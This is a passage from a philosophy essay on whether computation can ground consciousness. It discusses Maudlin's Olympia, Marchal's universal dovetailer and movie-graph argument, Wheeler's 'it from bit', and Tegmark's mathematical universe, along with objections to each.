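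In 2012 the philosopher Gary Bartlett argued that this does not work. In his view, if a system can compute without being sensitive to its inputs, then rocks and pails of water compute too, and some of their computations might be enough for a mind. Computationalists answer Putnam's argument about the rock by requiring that sensitivity, but then experience depends on more than present activity, as in Olympia. Percy (2024) describes a similar problem, in which each computational theory he examines is under pressure to weaken its claim that computation is causally relevant, its claim that the material doesn't matter, or its ability to avoid finding minds almost everywhere. He thinks that some complex algorithms might escape this problem, but that none specified so far does.

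*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) rejects the claim that only activity matters. If we piled a computer's switches in a heap, with many extra wires carrying unrelated signals, we could learn little about the computation by watching which switches were on unless we also knew which switches affected which. The paper also says that a computer that breaks down on an unexpected input can still carry out a computation, provided that it checks at every step whether anything has gone wrong. In Olympia the floats do the checking, so jamming the copies of Klara need not end the toothache. This would solve the problem of the rusting chains, but removing the floats might still end the toothache, even though they don't move during the expected run either.

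Kanai and Ma propose that the parts responsible for a system's other possible responses must also be at work in the actual run. In machine 1, for example, the connection that copies the second bit into the third is active at every step, and it would pass on a different value if we changed the second bit. Olympia's other responses depend on copies of Klara that never move, so Olympia fails the test. (Kanai and Ma call the arm the idle part, which seems to be a slip.)

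But ordinary programs also have idle parts. If a program handles red and green objects with different routines, the routine for green does nothing while the camera faces a tomato. Kanai and Ma therefore still have to answer Bishop's question about whether deleting unused routines would change the experience, which would mean that idle parts matter.

Maudlin had suggested a similar condition at the end of his paper: besides running the program, the physical activity itself must directly support the program's structure. Kanai and Ma also say that implementing a computation is not enough for consciousness and that a stricter relation matters. This seems the best response to Olympia, but anyone who gives it accepts much of what Maudlin wanted to show, because two machines could then run the same program and differ in whether they have a toothache.

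### From digital survival to a program that runs everything

Marchal starts from computationalism and asks what it implies about matter. He makes three assumptions. The first is that a digital copy could replace a person's brain, at some level of detail, without the person noticing any change. He describes accepting this as saying yes to the doctor who offers the operation. The second, Church's thesis, implies that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can. The third is that statements of arithmetic are true or false independently of people and of any physical universe.

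If people can survive as digital copies, they can also travel by having one machine scan and destroy their bodies and another rebuild them elsewhere from the data. Marchal asks what the traveler and an outside observer would each write in their diaries on several such journeys.

| Journey | Observer's diary | Traveler's diary |
|---|---|---|
| From Brussels to Helsinki | One arrival | "I am in Helsinki" |
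| The same, after the data have been in storage for a year | One arrival, a year late | "I am in Helsinki" |
| From Brussels to both Washington and Moscow | Two arrivals | "I am in Washington" in one copy, "I am in Moscow" in the other |
| The same, with a delay in one of the cities | Two arrivals at different times | As before |
| From Brussels to Amsterdam, without destroying the original | One arrival, and one person still in Brussels | "I am in Amsterdam" in one copy, "I am in Brussels" in the other |

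Before the journey to Washington and Moscow, the traveler knows exactly what will happen but can't predict which city they will find themselves in. Marchal assigns each city a probability of 1/2. Neither copy can notice a delay, so he thinks the probabilities should stay the same however long the delay for one copy. For the same reason, a person scanned in Brussels and left alive should assign a probability of 1/2 to finding themselves in Amsterdam. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish 2016) treats the question of which copy the traveler will really be as ill-posed. Marchal's argument requires only that travelers can reasonably have expectations about what they will experience, and that delays don't change those expectations.

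The copies might also live inside a simulation. If it were detailed enough, they couldn't tell it from a real city, at least for a while, so Marchal thinks the probabilities would again be the same.

He then introduces the universal dovetailer, a program that runs every possible program. It can't run them one after another, because some never finish, and no general method can identify those in advance. To see why, suppose we could list all the programs that always finish and give a number as their result, as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. We could then write a program that takes a number n, runs Pₙ on n and adds 1. This program always finishes too, so it must be on the list, say as Pₖ. But then Pₖ(k) = Pₖ(k) + 1, which is impossible.

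The dovetailer therefore alternates between programs. In a simple version, it runs one step of the first program in the first round. In every later round it runs one more step of each program it has started, and then the first step of a new one. After 100 rounds it has run 5,050 steps, 100 of them from the first program and one from the hundredth. If it runs forever, it eventually reaches every step of every program.

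Some of those programs simulate a person about to drop a pen, in exactly the state a real person is in now. By the earlier steps, neither the long wait nor the simulation affects what this person should expect, so the person's next experience could come from any of these programs. In some the pen falls, and in others it hovers or turns into a bird. Marchal concludes that if our universe ever runs a complete dovetailer, physicists can correctly predict that the pen will fall only if the programs in which it falls outweigh the others.

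### Taking away the computer

Marchal's eighth step is meant to show that it makes no difference whether our universe is big enough, or will last long enough, to run the dovetailer. It relies on Olympia or on his own thought experiment, which Standish describes. A network of artificial neurons in a glass plate exchanges light signals while a camera films it. Someone then cuts the connections and projects the film onto the plate, so that the neurons light up just as before. The plate no longer affects what happens, so we can remove it, and we can switch off the lamp for the same reason. Only a moving strip of film remains. Since motion is relative, the film would have to be conscious whenever somebody moved past it.

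Marchal takes this to show that a computationalist can't tie a pain to physical activity at a particular place and time. The pain has to belong to a type of computation, and he thinks every such computation exists in arithmetic, because facts about what a program does at each step are arithmetical facts. A physical dovetailer is then unnecessary. The laws of physics would have to follow from the relative weights of all the computations that pass through a person's present state.

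In *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal (2023) argues that computationalism changes the mind-body problem into one about why we believe in a world of bodies, and does not solve it by itself. If he is right, computationalists can't excuse themselves by pointing out that matter is unexplained too, because they must themselves explain why there appears to be matter.

### It from bit and the mathematical universe

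The physicist John Wheeler reached a related view without starting from computationalism. In 1989 he suggested that every particle, every field and even space-time owes its existence to the answers that measurements give to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a detector registered a photon. He summed up this idea as "it from bit". In his 1995 paper, Chalmers noted that Wheeler's bits are states that differ from one another and have different effects, but that the theory doesn't specify what the states are. He speculated that information might have both a physical aspect and an experiential one. On this view, information connects matter with experience, but experience is still basic.

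Max Tegmark made a more radical proposal in *The Mathematical Universe* (2008). He argued that if a world exists independently of human beings, a complete description of it must be free of human concepts, and that only a mathematical structure could satisfy such a description. He concluded that the physical world is a mathematical structure, and that all other mathematical structures exist in the same sense. On this view, time is part of the structure, so nothing has to run. In the Game of Life, for instance, a row of three cells becomes a column and then a row again. That series would exist as a mathematical object whether or not anyone played it with lamps or coins.

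Tegmark thinks that we live in one mathematical structure among many. Marchal thinks that a person's present state belongs to infinitely many computations at once, and that physics comes from all of them together. If either is right, a brain contains no hidden stuff that a program could lack, which would help computationalists against Russellian monists. But people who think that structure must be the structure of something will ask what a mathematical universe is the structure of, just as they ask about a physical one.

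### Whether anything happens in arithmetic

The philosopher Paul Schweizer points out that an abstract Turing machine does not exist in time or space, and holds that it can perform an actual computation only when a suitable arrangement of matter and energy realizes it. Even if it is true forever that a certain program reaches state 110 at its third step, that truth does not seem to be a run of the program, just as a correct timetable is not a train journey.

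Defenders of Marchal or Tegmark can answer that the time in a run is only the order of its steps. A simulated person at a later step has memories of earlier ones, and the passage of time may be nothing more than this. This is a possible view of time, but it leaves open whether states that merely stand in the right order can include a toothache. Each state of a physical computer causes the next, whereas each step in arithmetic only follows from the one before by a rule. Chalmers's conditions on implementation concern physical parts and their effects on one another, so a computationalist who accepts them has no reason to treat the two cases alike.

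Marchal's eighth step is supposed to give such a reason, but it seems to prove too little. Olympia reduces activity by adding a vast amount of matter, since there is a copy of Klara for every step. If the toothache depends partly on what these copies would do, it still depends on physical things. A computationalist can therefore reject the claim that only present activity matters, and accept the odd consequence about rusting chains, without giving up matter. Anyone persuaded by Olympia also seems to have little reason to prefer Marchal's conclusion, because if an idle chain cannot make the difference between pain and no pain, it would be surprising if pain could exist in arithmetic, where nothing moves.

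Standish raises a different objection to the story of the film. The film exists only because the original network once ran and had the experience, so the experience may belong only to that run and need not occur again when the film is replayed. He also argues that step eight fails if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, because other inputs then occur in other branches of the universe, where Olympia's spare machinery is used. But he thinks such a multiverse would contain every possible human experience, so Marchal's first seven steps would apply to it without the eighth.

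Even that would not show that there is no matter, because the multiverse would be physical. Marchal himself uses Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not assume more things than we need, to conclude that there is no matter because it explains nothing. His claim that matter explains nothing depends on whether he can derive physics without it.

### Weighing infinitely many computations

To recover physics, Marchal has to show that a person about to drop a pen should expect it to fall. Counting the programs won't work, because infinitely many contain a falling pen and infinitely many contain something else. The proportion in an infinite collection can depend on how we list it. If we list the whole numbers as 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., half of them are even. If we list two odd numbers before each even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, ..., every number still appears, but only a third of those listed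 are even.

Standish proposes giving a program ℓ bits long the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program counts for about a thousandth and a 20-bit program for about a millionth. The weight of an experience is the sum of the weights of all the programs that eventually produce it. This gives some reason to expect an orderly world, since a program with a few simple laws can be shorter than one that lists exceptions. The dovetailer is also one of these programs, but it adds the same weight to every experience because it produces them all.

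A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Standish says the choice of machine doesn't affect the weights, but the usual mathematical result is weaker. If translating programs between two machines' languages requires 30 extra bits, the weights can differ by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. It is also unclear why short programs should count for more, given that all programs exist equally in arithmetic. Tegmark has a similar difficulty, because he needs a way to compare all the mathematical structures in which someone like us might live.

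Marchal tries to avoid choosing weights directly. He considers an ideal machine that reasons correctly about what it can prove, and asks which predictions it could treat as certain. He finds that the logic of these predictions shares some principles with quantum logic, the logic of statements about quantum measurements. He regards this as a first confirmation, but leaves open whether his logics allow violations of Bell's inequality, a limit on correlations that quantum systems exceed in experiments. Sharing some principles with quantum logic is still far from predicting the electron's mass, or even that dropped objects fall.

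### What becomes of the toothache

Marchal also uses the ideal machine to discuss sensations. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent machine of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so there are truths about itself that it can't prove. Marchal identifies sensations with a class of truths that the machine can, in a sense, measure but cannot communicate. This might help explain why people can't put the look of red into words, much as McDermott's robot can't say what green is like. But a truth that a machine can't prove need not feel like anything to the machine, and nobody supposes that its own consistency does.

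His argument also assumes experience from the start. Saying yes to the doctor means assuming that the patient has experiences and that the right digital copy would continue them. The rest of the argument concerns which experiences the patient should expect. Chalmers could accept these assumptions without thinking that they solve the hard problem.

Tegmark describes consciousness as the way information feels when a system processes it in certain complex ways. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why information should feel like anything, and the question is just as hard if the system is a mathematical structure. Wheeler's proposal has a further problem because it starts from measurements. It presupposes experience if those measurements require conscious observers, and leaves it unexplained if a detector's click is enough.
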